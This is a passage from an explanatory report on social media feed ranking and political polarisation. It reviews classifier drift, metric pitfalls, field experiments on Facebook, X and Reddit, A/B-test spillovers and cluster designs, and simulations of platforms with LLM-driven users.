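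An update to the bridging classifier can also change the ranking. Suppose a new version gives less extreme scores, so that post A moves from 0.2 to 0.35 and post B from 0.8 to 0.65. The gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, and B now ranks first only if the weight on bridging is above 0.10. A platform with a weight of 0.08 would have shown B first before the update and would show A first afterwards, even though nobody had decided to value bridging less.

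Classifiers still need updates, because people invent new slurs and coded insults, and an old classifier gradually misses more of them. Language models pose the same difficulty. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model behind the "latest" label in OpenAI's moderation service can change. People can also change a model's written instructions, often without keeping a record.

The easiest mistake is to rank posts with a classifier and then use the same classifier to judge the result. The average bridging score of the posts people see will rise almost automatically, whether or not anyone feels differently. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar problem in AI research, where Perspective was used to label training data, filter the text language models learned from, and grade the finished models, so its errors counted as correct answers.

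Finally, a metric can improve because unhappy people leave, as average well-being did in the example of the minority that left the platform. If a new feed annoys the most hostile users into quitting, average warmth rises even though nobody has become warmer.

Even if equal numbers of people drop out of each group, they could be different kinds of people. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found similar drop-out with and without changed feeds, and also checked for this difference. The researchers predicted each person's chance of completing a survey from characteristics such as education, party and initial polarisation, and the predictions worked about equally well in both groups. A platform could run the same checks on people who close their accounts.

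### Do the remedies work?

*Bridging Systems* recommends a broad set of metrics that capture different parts of the goal. This makes it harder to improve the scores without achieving the goal, provided the metrics fail in different ways. Scores for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation rise and fall together, so using all three provides little more protection than using one. A survey about warmth, a count of people who quit and a question about bad experiences would be more useful. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the polarisation index improved slightly while people's reported experiences on the platforms got slightly worse. A team measuring only polarisation would have missed the decline.

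Using more metrics also makes false alarms more likely. If a platform tests ten independent metrics and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive on each, it has a 40% chance of seeing at least one effect when there is none. A team could pick out an improvement that was due to chance, or dismiss a real harm as bad luck. It should decide in advance which metrics can stop a launch and how large a change has to be to stop it.

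Fresh surveys are the best protection against bait and drifting classifiers, because a writer who fools the classifier doesn't necessarily fool readers. But surveys protect less well if the platform also trains its ranking on the answers. A system trained to raise in-feed thermometer ratings could put a heart-warming post just before the question, and the effect might fade within minutes. The platform should therefore keep some questions out of the training data and ask some of them outside the feed, days later. For example, it could train on answers about warmth and hold out questions about comfort with friendship and trust in strangers. Even then, surveys don't identify which post caused a problem, and they leave out people who never answer.

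Holdout groups help detect slow and cumulative effects. A platform picks a small random share of users and keeps them on the old ranking for months or years while everyone else gets each new version. If ten launches have each lowered warmth by 0.4 degrees, a comparison with the holdout group could reveal the total drop of four degrees even though the individual tests missed it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had such a group of 2,729 people, who kept the platforms' own rankings throughout. Holdouts are much less useful against bait, because people in them also see posts by writers who have adapted to the new ranking. They also require the platform to keep some users on a feed that it believes is worse.

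Audits can show whether a change comes from the classifier or from the posts. Auditors can rescore a fixed set of posts with every new version of the classifier, so that any change in the scores comes from the classifier. They can also have people label a fresh sample of posts every month. If the scores on the old posts are stable but the classifier agrees less and less with the new labels, then language has changed or writers have learned to fool the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare them with the scores of any replacement after Perspective closes.

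Hartmann and colleagues want auditors who are independent of whoever maintains the classifier, along with published findings and a record of what changed in response. They also call for separate accuracy figures for each language, because a classifier can have a good average and still barely work in Hindi. They argue that outside audits are now technically feasible and that the main obstacle is governance. None of the classifiers they reviewed both keeps its versions fixed and states clearly what it measures and where it stops working.

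An audit would probably also find errors that retraining on isolated sentences cannot fix. Whether a slur is an attack or a joke between friends depends on who is speaking and to whom. A classifier could account for this if it had information about the writer, the target and the earlier conversation. The platform would then have to process more personal data about the people who face the most abuse and have the most to lose if the data leak.

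## What happened when researchers changed feeds and measured these outcomes?

The main experiments comparing changed and unchanged feeds took place in the United States. Most found no change in how people felt about the other party, and the rest found a change of roughly one or two degrees on the 100-degree feeling thermometer.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 presidential election, a group of academics ran several experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta could not block publication and did not pay the academics.

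In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation.

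Another experiment reduced the number of reshares, which are posts that users pass on from someone else. People's political attitudes did not change, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andrew Guess, who worked on all these studies.

The third change targeted echo chambers. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users from late September to late December. For half of them, Facebook showed all posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning lower in the feed, whether or not the posts were about politics.

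| Source of the posts people saw | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the user's leaning | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Has the opposite leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Has no clear leaning | 25.6% | 35.9% |

More of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning than to sources on the other side. People also partly resisted the change. When they saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than people with the usual feed to react to it or comment on it.

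When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content in people's Facebook feeds, none of the eight main attitudes they measured changed detectably, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They suggest this is because politics and news are a small part of what people see on Facebook, and Facebook is a small part of what people hear about politics. They also point out that, for ethical reasons, they didn't test increasing like-minded content. Increasing it might have done more harm than reducing it did good.

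### Facebook's emergency changes

The chronological feed experiment compared the new feed with Facebook's usual ranking, but the usual ranking changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to show people less news from untrustworthy sources after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

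Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate the effect of the emergency changes. In the period when the changes were probably active, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the usual feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 posts for every 100. Without a 24% fall, the usual feed would have contained about 78, so the normal difference might be nearer 22% than 41%. This is a rough calculation, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment.

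The dispute over misinformation also weakens the finding on polarisation, although Bagchi and colleagues did not measure hostility. If the emergency changes also made the usual feed calmer, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually calm one and could have missed a harmful effect of Facebook's normal ranking. The experiments on reshares and like-minded sources were probably less affected. They adjusted Facebook's ranking without replacing it, so the emergency changes presumably reached both groups.

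Bagchi and colleagues also raise the more general problem that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms in advance, as researchers do with their experiments. A company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed for a few months and then change it back.

### Fewer hostile posts on X

Researchers can change a feed without the platform's help by using a browser extension that intercepts posts before they appear on screen. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 and published the study in *Science* in 2025. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 were in an experiment that tested showing fewer hostile political posts, and 529 were in one that tested showing more. Each experiment had its own control group. The study lasted ten days, and the extension changed feeds only during the last seven.

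People who saw fewer hostile posts finished 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more finished 2.5 degrees colder. Each result is weak evidence on its own, because the first is compatible with a true effect anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and the second with an effect from 0.17 to 4.79. But the two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

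Participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which about 17 counted as hostile. Going by these averages, the first test removed about 15 hostile posts a day and the second added only about four, yet the effects on warmth were similar in size. Adding a hostile post may affect warmth more than removing one, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

In the study, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so it seems unlikely that the results came from participants guessing the purpose of the study and giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

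The study found no statistically significant effect on engagement, but it was too small to rule out that showing people fewer hostile posts reduces reposting, which would worry a platform. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the control group, a difference of more than a third. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07%, against 0.52% for controls.

The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted. The participants were also people the change was likely to affect. All of them identified as Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds had to be about politics or social issues.

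### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The experiments with Meta switched off the algorithmic feed for people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also switched it on for people who were used to a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the algorithmic feed, and the rest had been using the chronological one.

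Switching the algorithm on moved people's political opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change any of these opinions.

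Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed them fewer posts by news organisations and more by political activists than the chronological feed did, and some of them began to follow conservative activists. Those accounts would stay in their feeds even after they switched back. To check this, the researchers collected the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on, and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had not switched. So an experiment that only turns an algorithm off can find no effect even if the algorithm has already changed people's opinions.

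One weakness of this explanation is that people chose their original feed, and those who had picked the chronological one were older, better educated and more interested in news. The researchers found that the results held when they adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish for control.

Affective polarisation did not change when people turned the algorithm on or off. The index that combined it with party loyalty moved by less than 0.01 SD in either case. A platform that measured only hostility between the parties would have missed the effect on opinions.

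### Five new rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested the widest range of changes. Its organisers invited other researchers to propose rankings, chose three with the help of a panel of judges, and added two of their own. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people. A browser extension applied each ranking to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of about 1,400 of them, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

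- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if classifiers found qualities such as compassion and curiosity in them.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same but also moved posts down for insults, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that go against type, such as a conservative praising a Democrat.
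- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the subjects already in a person's feed. They made up at most 15% of what the person saw.

These changes were substantial. The two bridging rankers, for example, moved the average post by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

The table shows the effect of each ranker compared with the control group. A negative number means less polarisation or a worse user experience, depending on the outcome measured. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

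| Ranker | Polarisation index (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
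| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

With all five rankers together, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, this would move an average person from the 50th percentile of hostility to about the 49th. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. The researchers note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so this reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. The effect sounds large in these terms partly because the gap has grown slowly.

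### Warmer to them or cooler to us?

The gap shrank because people's feelings towards the other party improved by 0.025 SD, on a measure combining the thermometer with comfort about friendship, and their feelings towards their own party worsened by 0.028 SD. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. The 1.5-degree fall in the gap was also not significant at the 5% level, but the change in the full index was.

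The researchers describe their 1.5-degree change in the gap as similar to the 2.1-degree rise in warmth towards the other party that Piccardi and colleagues found. But these are different measures. If a little under half of the change in the gap came from warmth towards the other party, as the index suggests, the figure comparable to 2.1 degrees is about 0.7 degrees.

### Did trust rise or fall?

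*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* also reports that trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, and treats this as a sign that the rankings improved how people felt about those outside their own party. This is doubtful because a higher number on the questionnaire's scale means less trust.

The researchers may have reversed the answers before analysing them, as is common, but the paper doesn't say so. If they didn't, the rankings made people slightly less trusting, and the largest effect came from Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, one of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarisation. Until the researchers clarify this or release the data, it would be unwise to count the trust result for or against the rankings.

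### Outcomes that did not move

The experiment found no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

These results don't prove that the rankings had no effect on these outcomes. The estimated rise in empathy was 0.012 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.055, so the true effect could be a slight decline or an improvement twice as large as the one in polarisation. The estimated rise in support for violence was 0.020 SD, with a margin of about 0.035, so there is no sign that calmer feelings made people less accepting of violence.

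### A worse experience and a mixed effect on time

People with changed feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on the index built from the Neely Center's questions. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of this difference. The researchers suggest that news can be depressing and that posts which contradict people's beliefs can be unpleasant. Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts that users may have valued.

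Add News reduced polarisation the most but also worsened user experience the most. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation by almost as much without clearly worsening user experience, so it is the more attractive of the two for a platform.

Overall, participants spent about 7% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Reddit, but about 11% more on X. These percentages are relative to average daily use of about 5.6 minutes on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X. The researchers don't know why X differed. They conclude that a platform can't assume its current ranking is the best for business, and that healthier rankings need not cost it money.

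The paper's overall figures for time spent may mainly describe the two bridging rankers. On every platform, the figures for all five rankers together are practically the same as those for the bridging rankers alone. For X, the paper reports an overall gain of 0.32 minutes a day, but a simple average of the five separate estimates would be about 0.13. The separate estimates are therefore a safer guide. They show that Diverse Approval clearly reduced time on X, by half a minute a day, or about a sixth.

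### How strong is the evidence?

Many participants dropped out of the experiment. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey. The early dropouts are unlikely to have biased the results, because nobody's feed changed for the first two weeks, so the new rankings can't have driven them away. Later, people dropped out at about the same rate whether or not their feeds had changed. But only 53% of the 9,386 answered either of the two later surveys, so the findings on attitudes depend on about 5,000 people.

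"Six months" also overstates how long participants had used the new feeds when they answered the surveys. The bridging rankers started on 6 September. The other three started in early October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook, a week or two before the pre-election survey. By the final survey in January, participants had seen changed feeds for about three to four months, which is still far longer than the week that Piccardi and colleagues tested.

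A more serious concern is that the researchers registered ten primary outcomes. With that many tests, one may well look significant by luck. A strict correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% here. The paper describes no correction of this kind. If the rankings had no effect, a change in polarisation at least as large as the observed fall, in either direction, would still occur about 2% of the time, so that result doesn't meet the stricter threshold. The decline in user experience does meet it, so on the strictest reading, the best-supported finding about attitudes or experiences is that the new feeds made people's experience slightly worse.

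That reading is probably too harsh on the polarisation result, which the researchers didn't find by searching through dozens of results for one that worked. They had registered polarisation as a primary outcome and had planned in advance to combine all five rankers, four of which were designed to reduce it.

Combining the rankers tests whether rankings designed by researchers can reduce polarisation, but it doesn't show which one a platform should pick. Each ranker's estimate has a margin of error of about 0.035 SD, so the experiment can't distinguish the best (−0.044) from the worst (−0.011). All five estimates point towards less polarisation, but they provide weaker support than five independent results would, because every ranker is compared with the same control group. If the people in that group happened to become a little more hostile by chance, all five rankers would look more effective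 than they are.

The extension worked only in the Chrome browser on a computer. At least 30% of a participant's social media use had to be on a computer, and the feeds on their phones stayed the same, so someone who did half of their scrolling on a phone got about half the change. The researchers expect larger effects if a platform changed its feeds everywhere, which seems reasonable because people would be exposed to more of the change. They also had to approach more than 250,000 people to find their sample, and people willing to let a stranger's software read their feeds may not react like everyone else.

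X may account for much of the effect. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer statistically significant. The smaller result could be due to chance, because the analysis included fewer people, but it would make sense for the new rankings to help most on X, where people see the most political arguments.

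### Compared with one-off exercises

Psychologists and political scientists have reduced hostility more without changing feeds. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The treatments, which included correcting people's false beliefs about the other party, reduced animosity by an average of 5.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale. That is more than three times the change in the gap in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, but the effect faded within two weeks.

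A feed might have an advantage over a one-off exercise because it can repeat a small effect every day. Suppose an exercise lowers hostility by 5.4 points and the effect fades evenly to nothing over 14 days. The reduction averages 2.7 points over the two weeks, or about 38 "point-days". A feed that kept hostility 0.7 points lower for a year would achieve about 256 point-days, and it would reach people who would never sign up for an exercise.

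The calculation assumes that the feed's effect lasts as long as the feed does. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* goes further and calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent. The evidence for this is limited. The researchers argue that the effect they measured should have settled, because users usually adapt to a new ranking within about three months. But they did not follow people for years or test what happened after the extension was removed.

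Sean Westwood, who co-wrote *Why Depolarization is Hard*, doubts that working on individuals can be enough. In Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), he argues that such efforts work against prevailing incentives as long as politics and the media reward outrage with votes and viewers. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* replies that ranking is part of that system of rewards, so a platform that changed its ranking would be changing those incentives. Its experiment could not show this, because it did not change the rewards for politicians and journalists.

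### Why do the results differ?

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* attributes the difference between its results and the null results at Meta mainly to the changes each project tested. This explanation comes partly from people who also worked on the Meta studies, including Guess. The Meta studies tested chronological ranking and fewer posts from like-minded sources, which change when a post appears or who wrote it but do little about whether it is hostile. Comparing the Facebook study of like-minded sources with the X study of hostile posts suggests how much this could matter.

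| | Fewer like-minded sources (Facebook, 2020) | Fewer hostile posts (X, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts seen per day | 267 | 158 |
| Share about politics | About 7% for a typical user | 32% |
| Uncivil or hostile posts seen per day | About 8 | About 17 |
| How many of these the change removed | About 1 | About 15 |
| Effect on feelings about the other party | None detected | 2.1 degrees warmer |

The two studies defined hostility differently, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but the Facebook experiment changed the sources of dozens of posts a day while removing about one uncivil post. If hostile posts are what make people dislike the other party, there was little reason to expect the experiment to reduce that dislike.

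The lasting influence of an algorithm is a less complete explanation. Gauthier and colleagues show how people could keep the opinions they picked up from an algorithmic feed after switching it off, which may be why Guess and colleagues found no effect on political opinions. It doesn't explain the lack of an effect on hostility, because switching the algorithm on did not raise hostility in Gauthier's experiment either.

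A lack of precision may not explain the Facebook results. Although Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects beyond ±0.12 SD across all their outcomes, they calculate that their sample could have detected an effect on affective polarisation as small as 0.019 SD. They would therefore probably have noticed if reducing like-minded content had helped as much as the five new rankings did (0.027 SD).

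The earlier experiments by Levy and by Bail and colleagues also fit the idea that the type of content matters. Levy's experiment used posts from news organisations, as in Add News, and reduced hostility by about one degree. In Bail and colleagues' experiment, the account that backfired among Republicans retweeted politicians and commentators. The comparison is loose because Levy measured hostility and Bail and colleagues measured opinions.

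The evidence is strongest for removing hostile political posts. This helped in the test by Piccardi and colleagues and was part of one of the two successful rankers in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. It is less certain whether it keeps helping after several months, but a simpler experiment could test this. If the Challenge had assigned half of its 9,386 participants to the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranker and half to the control group, the margin of error for that ranker would have been about 0.02 SD instead of 0.03, and an effect of 0.042 SD would have been hard to attribute to chance.

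## Why do ordinary platform tests miss effects between groups?

Platforms usually test a new ranking with an A/B test. They give the new feed to a small, random share of users, leave everyone else on the old one, and compare average outcomes between the two. The feed experiments in the previous section used this design. It works well for many product changes, but it assumes that one user's feed doesn't affect other users' outcomes, which is often false when the outcome is how social groups get along.

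### What an A/B test assumes

Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Network experimentation at scale*, explain the problem as Facebook's engineers met it. A platform wants to know the effect of a full launch:

platform-wide effect = average outcome if everyone has the new feed − average outcome if nobody has it

An A/B test measures something else:

A/B estimate = average outcome of people with the new feed − average outcome of people with the old feed, while both use the same platform

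An ordinary platform test compares users who get a new feed with users who keep the old one. The difference between them is guaranteed to match the effect of giving everyone the new feed only if one person's feed has no effect on anyone else. An effect on people whose own feeds did not change is called a spillover. For example, if a new feed makes some Democrats less rude, Republicans in both test groups benefit, and the comparison misses it.

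Both groups also read posts by the same people. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) point out that someone with a chronological feed still sees what friends found through the algorithm and passed on. The ranking model can also connect the groups. It usually learns from everyone's behaviour, so the test group's clicks can slightly change the control group's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment on celebrity videos, treats its estimates as lower bounds for this reason.

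Writers respond to their audience as a whole. If 1% of a politician's followers have a calmer feed, a politician whose attacks usually get 10,000 likes will not notice losing 100 of them.

### Why a bigger test doesn't help

Suppose a new ranking would lower hostility by 3 points if everyone had it. One point comes from the change to each person's own feed, and 2 come from changes in how other people write and behave. Assume this second effect grows in proportion to the share of users who have the new ranking.

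| Share of users with the new feed | Fall in hostility, new feed | Fall in hostility, old feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2.98 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 100% | 3 | nobody left | no comparison |

A test on 1% of users shows a fall of 1 point and misses the other 2. Testing on half of all users gives the same result, because the spillover now reaches both groups and cancels out when they are compared. The 99% row describes a holdout test, in which 1% of users stay on the old ranking. A long holdout can reveal slow effects of people's own feeds, but like a small test, it misses the spillover.

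Spillovers can also make an A/B test overstate an effect. Facebook tested a ranking that favoured job advertisements with few applicants, and counted applications to jobs that had none so far. In the ordinary test, the new ranking increased these applications by 71.8%. But when people with the new ranking applied first, those jobs no longer counted as having no applicants, which lowered the count for people with the old ranking. When Karrer and colleagues assigned whole commuting zones to one ranking or the other, the increase was 49.7%.

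### Randomising whole communities

The commuting-zone test is an example of cluster randomisation. A platform divides its users into clusters, such as groups of friends or regions, and gives everyone in a cluster the same version of the feed. Each person's experience is then closer to what it would be after a full launch.

Karrer and colleagues describe a test on Facebook Stories, posts that viewers can answer with an emoji. A new design hid most of the emojis behind a button, and viewers who had it sent about 24% fewer emoji replies. An ordinary A/B test detected no change in the emoji replies that creators received, because each creator had viewers in both groups. When whole clusters of connected users were assigned to the same design, the test showed a 6.4% drop in emoji replies received.

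Even that figure was probably far too low. Every reply sent is also a reply received, so after a full launch both should fall by roughly 24%. The clusters missed much of the fall because only about 40% of interactions stayed inside them. If 40% of the spillover in the example above stayed inside clusters, a cluster test would find a fall of about 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 points. That is more than the 1 point an ordinary test would find, but well short of the full 3.

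Clusters of friends also have a weakness when the aim is to study a divide. Facebook's preferred method looks for clusters with high modularity, meaning many ties inside clusters and few between them. In a polarised network, this tends to put the two sides in different clusters. A test might then give the new feed to a cluster of Democrats while the Republicans they argue with keep the old one, so the experiment would not cover contact between the groups. Regions are likely to work better, since a town usually contains people from both sides, and so are online communities where the two sides already meet.

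Larger experimental units contain more of the spillover, but there are fewer of them. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes an experiment that assigned treatments by country to limit effects between friends. That leaves at most a couple of hundred units, which differ in language, politics and much else.

Platforms can run both kinds of test at once and compare the results to estimate the spillover. Facebook's system does this by default, and *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) reports a similar pair of tests on 2% of users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that the academic studies with Meta nevertheless randomised individuals.

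### How many answers a test needs

Feed experiments have found changes in affective polarisation of around 0.03 SD. To detect an effect of that size in a simple comparison of two groups, researchers need:

answers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For an effect of 0.03 SD, the test needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.03², or about 17,400 answers per group. An effect half that size would require four times as many answers.

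Clusters raise it further because people in the same cluster tend to give similar answers, so each extra answer adds less information. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of answers per cluster, and *r* is how alike those answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The test now needs about 191,000 answers per group, even though answers within a cluster are only slightly more alike than strangers' answers.

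Surveying a few people in each of many clusters requires fewer answers overall. With 50 answers per cluster, the design effect is only 1.49, and about 26,000 answers per group, from 520 clusters, would be enough. A test can include that many towns, but there are not that many countries. In Facebook's jobs test, the margin of error was 17.8 percentage points with commuting zones and 5.1 with individual users.

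Baseline surveys, which ask the same questions before the feed changes, reduce these numbers considerably. Most of the variation in hostility is between people who were already hostile and people who were not. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer removes much of it:

answers needed with a baseline = answers needed without one × (1 − correlation²)

If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces the number needed per group to 36%, from 17,400 to about 6,300. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* used a baseline survey this way, which helps explain how it detected such a small effect with only about 5,000 people answering later surveys. Karrer and colleagues report that regression adjustment, a general form of this technique, can cut the standard errors of commuting-zone tests by more than 30%, about as much as doubling the number of zones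 would.

None of this lets an ordinary A/B test measure the missing spillover. With a million answers, the test in the example would still give an estimate of 1 point, only a more precise one.

### Testing creators and staggering launches

To learn how creators respond to a change, a platform can split creators as well as viewers into groups. It might put 10% of each in a test group, show those viewers new content only from those creators, and set up a separate comparison group of the same size. The entire audience of the creators in the test group then experiences the change.

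Shen, Li and colleagues at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, measured the losses this causes in *The Price of Isolation* (2026). They ran the design on a large video platform without changing the ranking. When each group contained 10% of viewers, viewers who could see 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on posts from unfamiliar accounts than viewers who could see 70%. In a smaller group with 2% of viewers and creators, the loss was 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.

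The loss arises because the best of a thousand posts usually suits a viewer better than the best of a hundred. One might expect a huge platform to have plenty of good posts left, but Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how common outstanding matches are. If they are common enough, the share of engagement lost approaches:

loss = 1 − *p*^(1/α)

Here *p* is the share of creators that viewers can still see, and α is higher when outstanding matches are rarer. If α is 10 and viewers can still see 10% of creators, the loss is about 21%, however large the platform is.

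Both groups suffer the same loss, so comparing them can still be fair. But creators also lose most of their potential new audience, which might change what they write more than the new ranking does. If a platform also separated posts from friends, it would hide people's friends from them.

A staggered launch avoids this problem. The platform introduces the new feed region by region, in random order, and compares regions that have it with regions that don't have it yet. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention an unplanned staggered launch, the early spread of Facebook from campus to campus, which researchers have used to study Facebook's effect on mental health. That order was not random, so the early campuses may have differed from the late ones in other ways.

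Local writers can adapt as soon as their region changes, but national politicians and journalists have readers everywhere and may wait until most regions have switched, when few are left for comparison. The platform would have to leave long gaps between regional launches, which means delaying the new feed for many users even if it believes that feed is better.

### What people would pay for everyone to leave

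Economists have also asked people to value a change for everyone at once, which can reveal effects that an individual test cannot show. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money it would take for them to give up TikTok for four weeks while everybody else stayed. They then asked how much it would take if other participating students at the university were leaving too. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or want to be paid, for all participants to leave together.

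The researchers' later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives these average values:

| Choice | Value of four weeks of TikTok |
|---|---|
| Only the user leaves | $55 |
| The user leaves when others are leaving too | $39 |
| Users leave together | −$24 |
| Everyone leaves together, counting the views of students without accounts | −$43 |

The negative values mean that students would pay to get rid of the platform. Users most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. An A/B test that takes TikTok away from a few people can only produce a figure like the $55, which a company could easily take as proof that its users are better off with TikTok.

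Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the exercise with navigation apps to check whether students were expressing a general dislike of technology. Students still placed a positive value on these apps, even when everyone would lose them together. The choices could also have consequences, because the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of a university's students. In the Instagram version, participants put the chance of this at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less.

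These results measure how students value whole platforms over four weeks, so they don't show what a different ranking would be worth. They also don't measure hostility. Someone might, for example, pay to remove TikTok because friends stare at their phones at dinner. A platform could adapt the method by asking users how much they would value a calmer feed for themselves and for everyone, but users would have to guess what that would be like.

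### Simulated platforms

In a simulation, researchers can change every feed at once and let writers respond, without risk to anyone. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a small platform with 500 users, each simulated by a language model. Each user had a persona (a written description of a person) based on answers to a large American election survey, and could post about news, repost and follow other users.

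They soon followed mostly their own side, with about 8% of follows crossing party lines. Larooij and Törnberg then tested deliberately extreme versions of six changes. Favouring posts that scored well on Jigsaw's bridging attributes raised the cross-party share to about 13% and reduced strong partisans' advantage in attracting followers, but it concentrated attention on slightly fewer users. A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly but increased the partisans' advantage. Showing more posts from the other party changed little.

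Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the trouble may come more from how networks grow through emotional reposting than from ranking algorithms. If so, changing the ranking would achieve little, even if it changed in everyone's feed. But their results may depend heavily on how they described the users. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, used the same platform but removed a few statements from the personas, such as "You are a strong Democrat" and lists of what the person loves and hates, while keeping their ideology and main concerns. This raised the share of follows that crossed party lines from almost none to close to the 21.5% that earlier research had found among American state legislators on Twitter.

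No version matched all the real-world figures that Michailidis and colleagues checked. Simulated users can also err in the other direction. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that they often drift towards agreement where real users would keep arguing.

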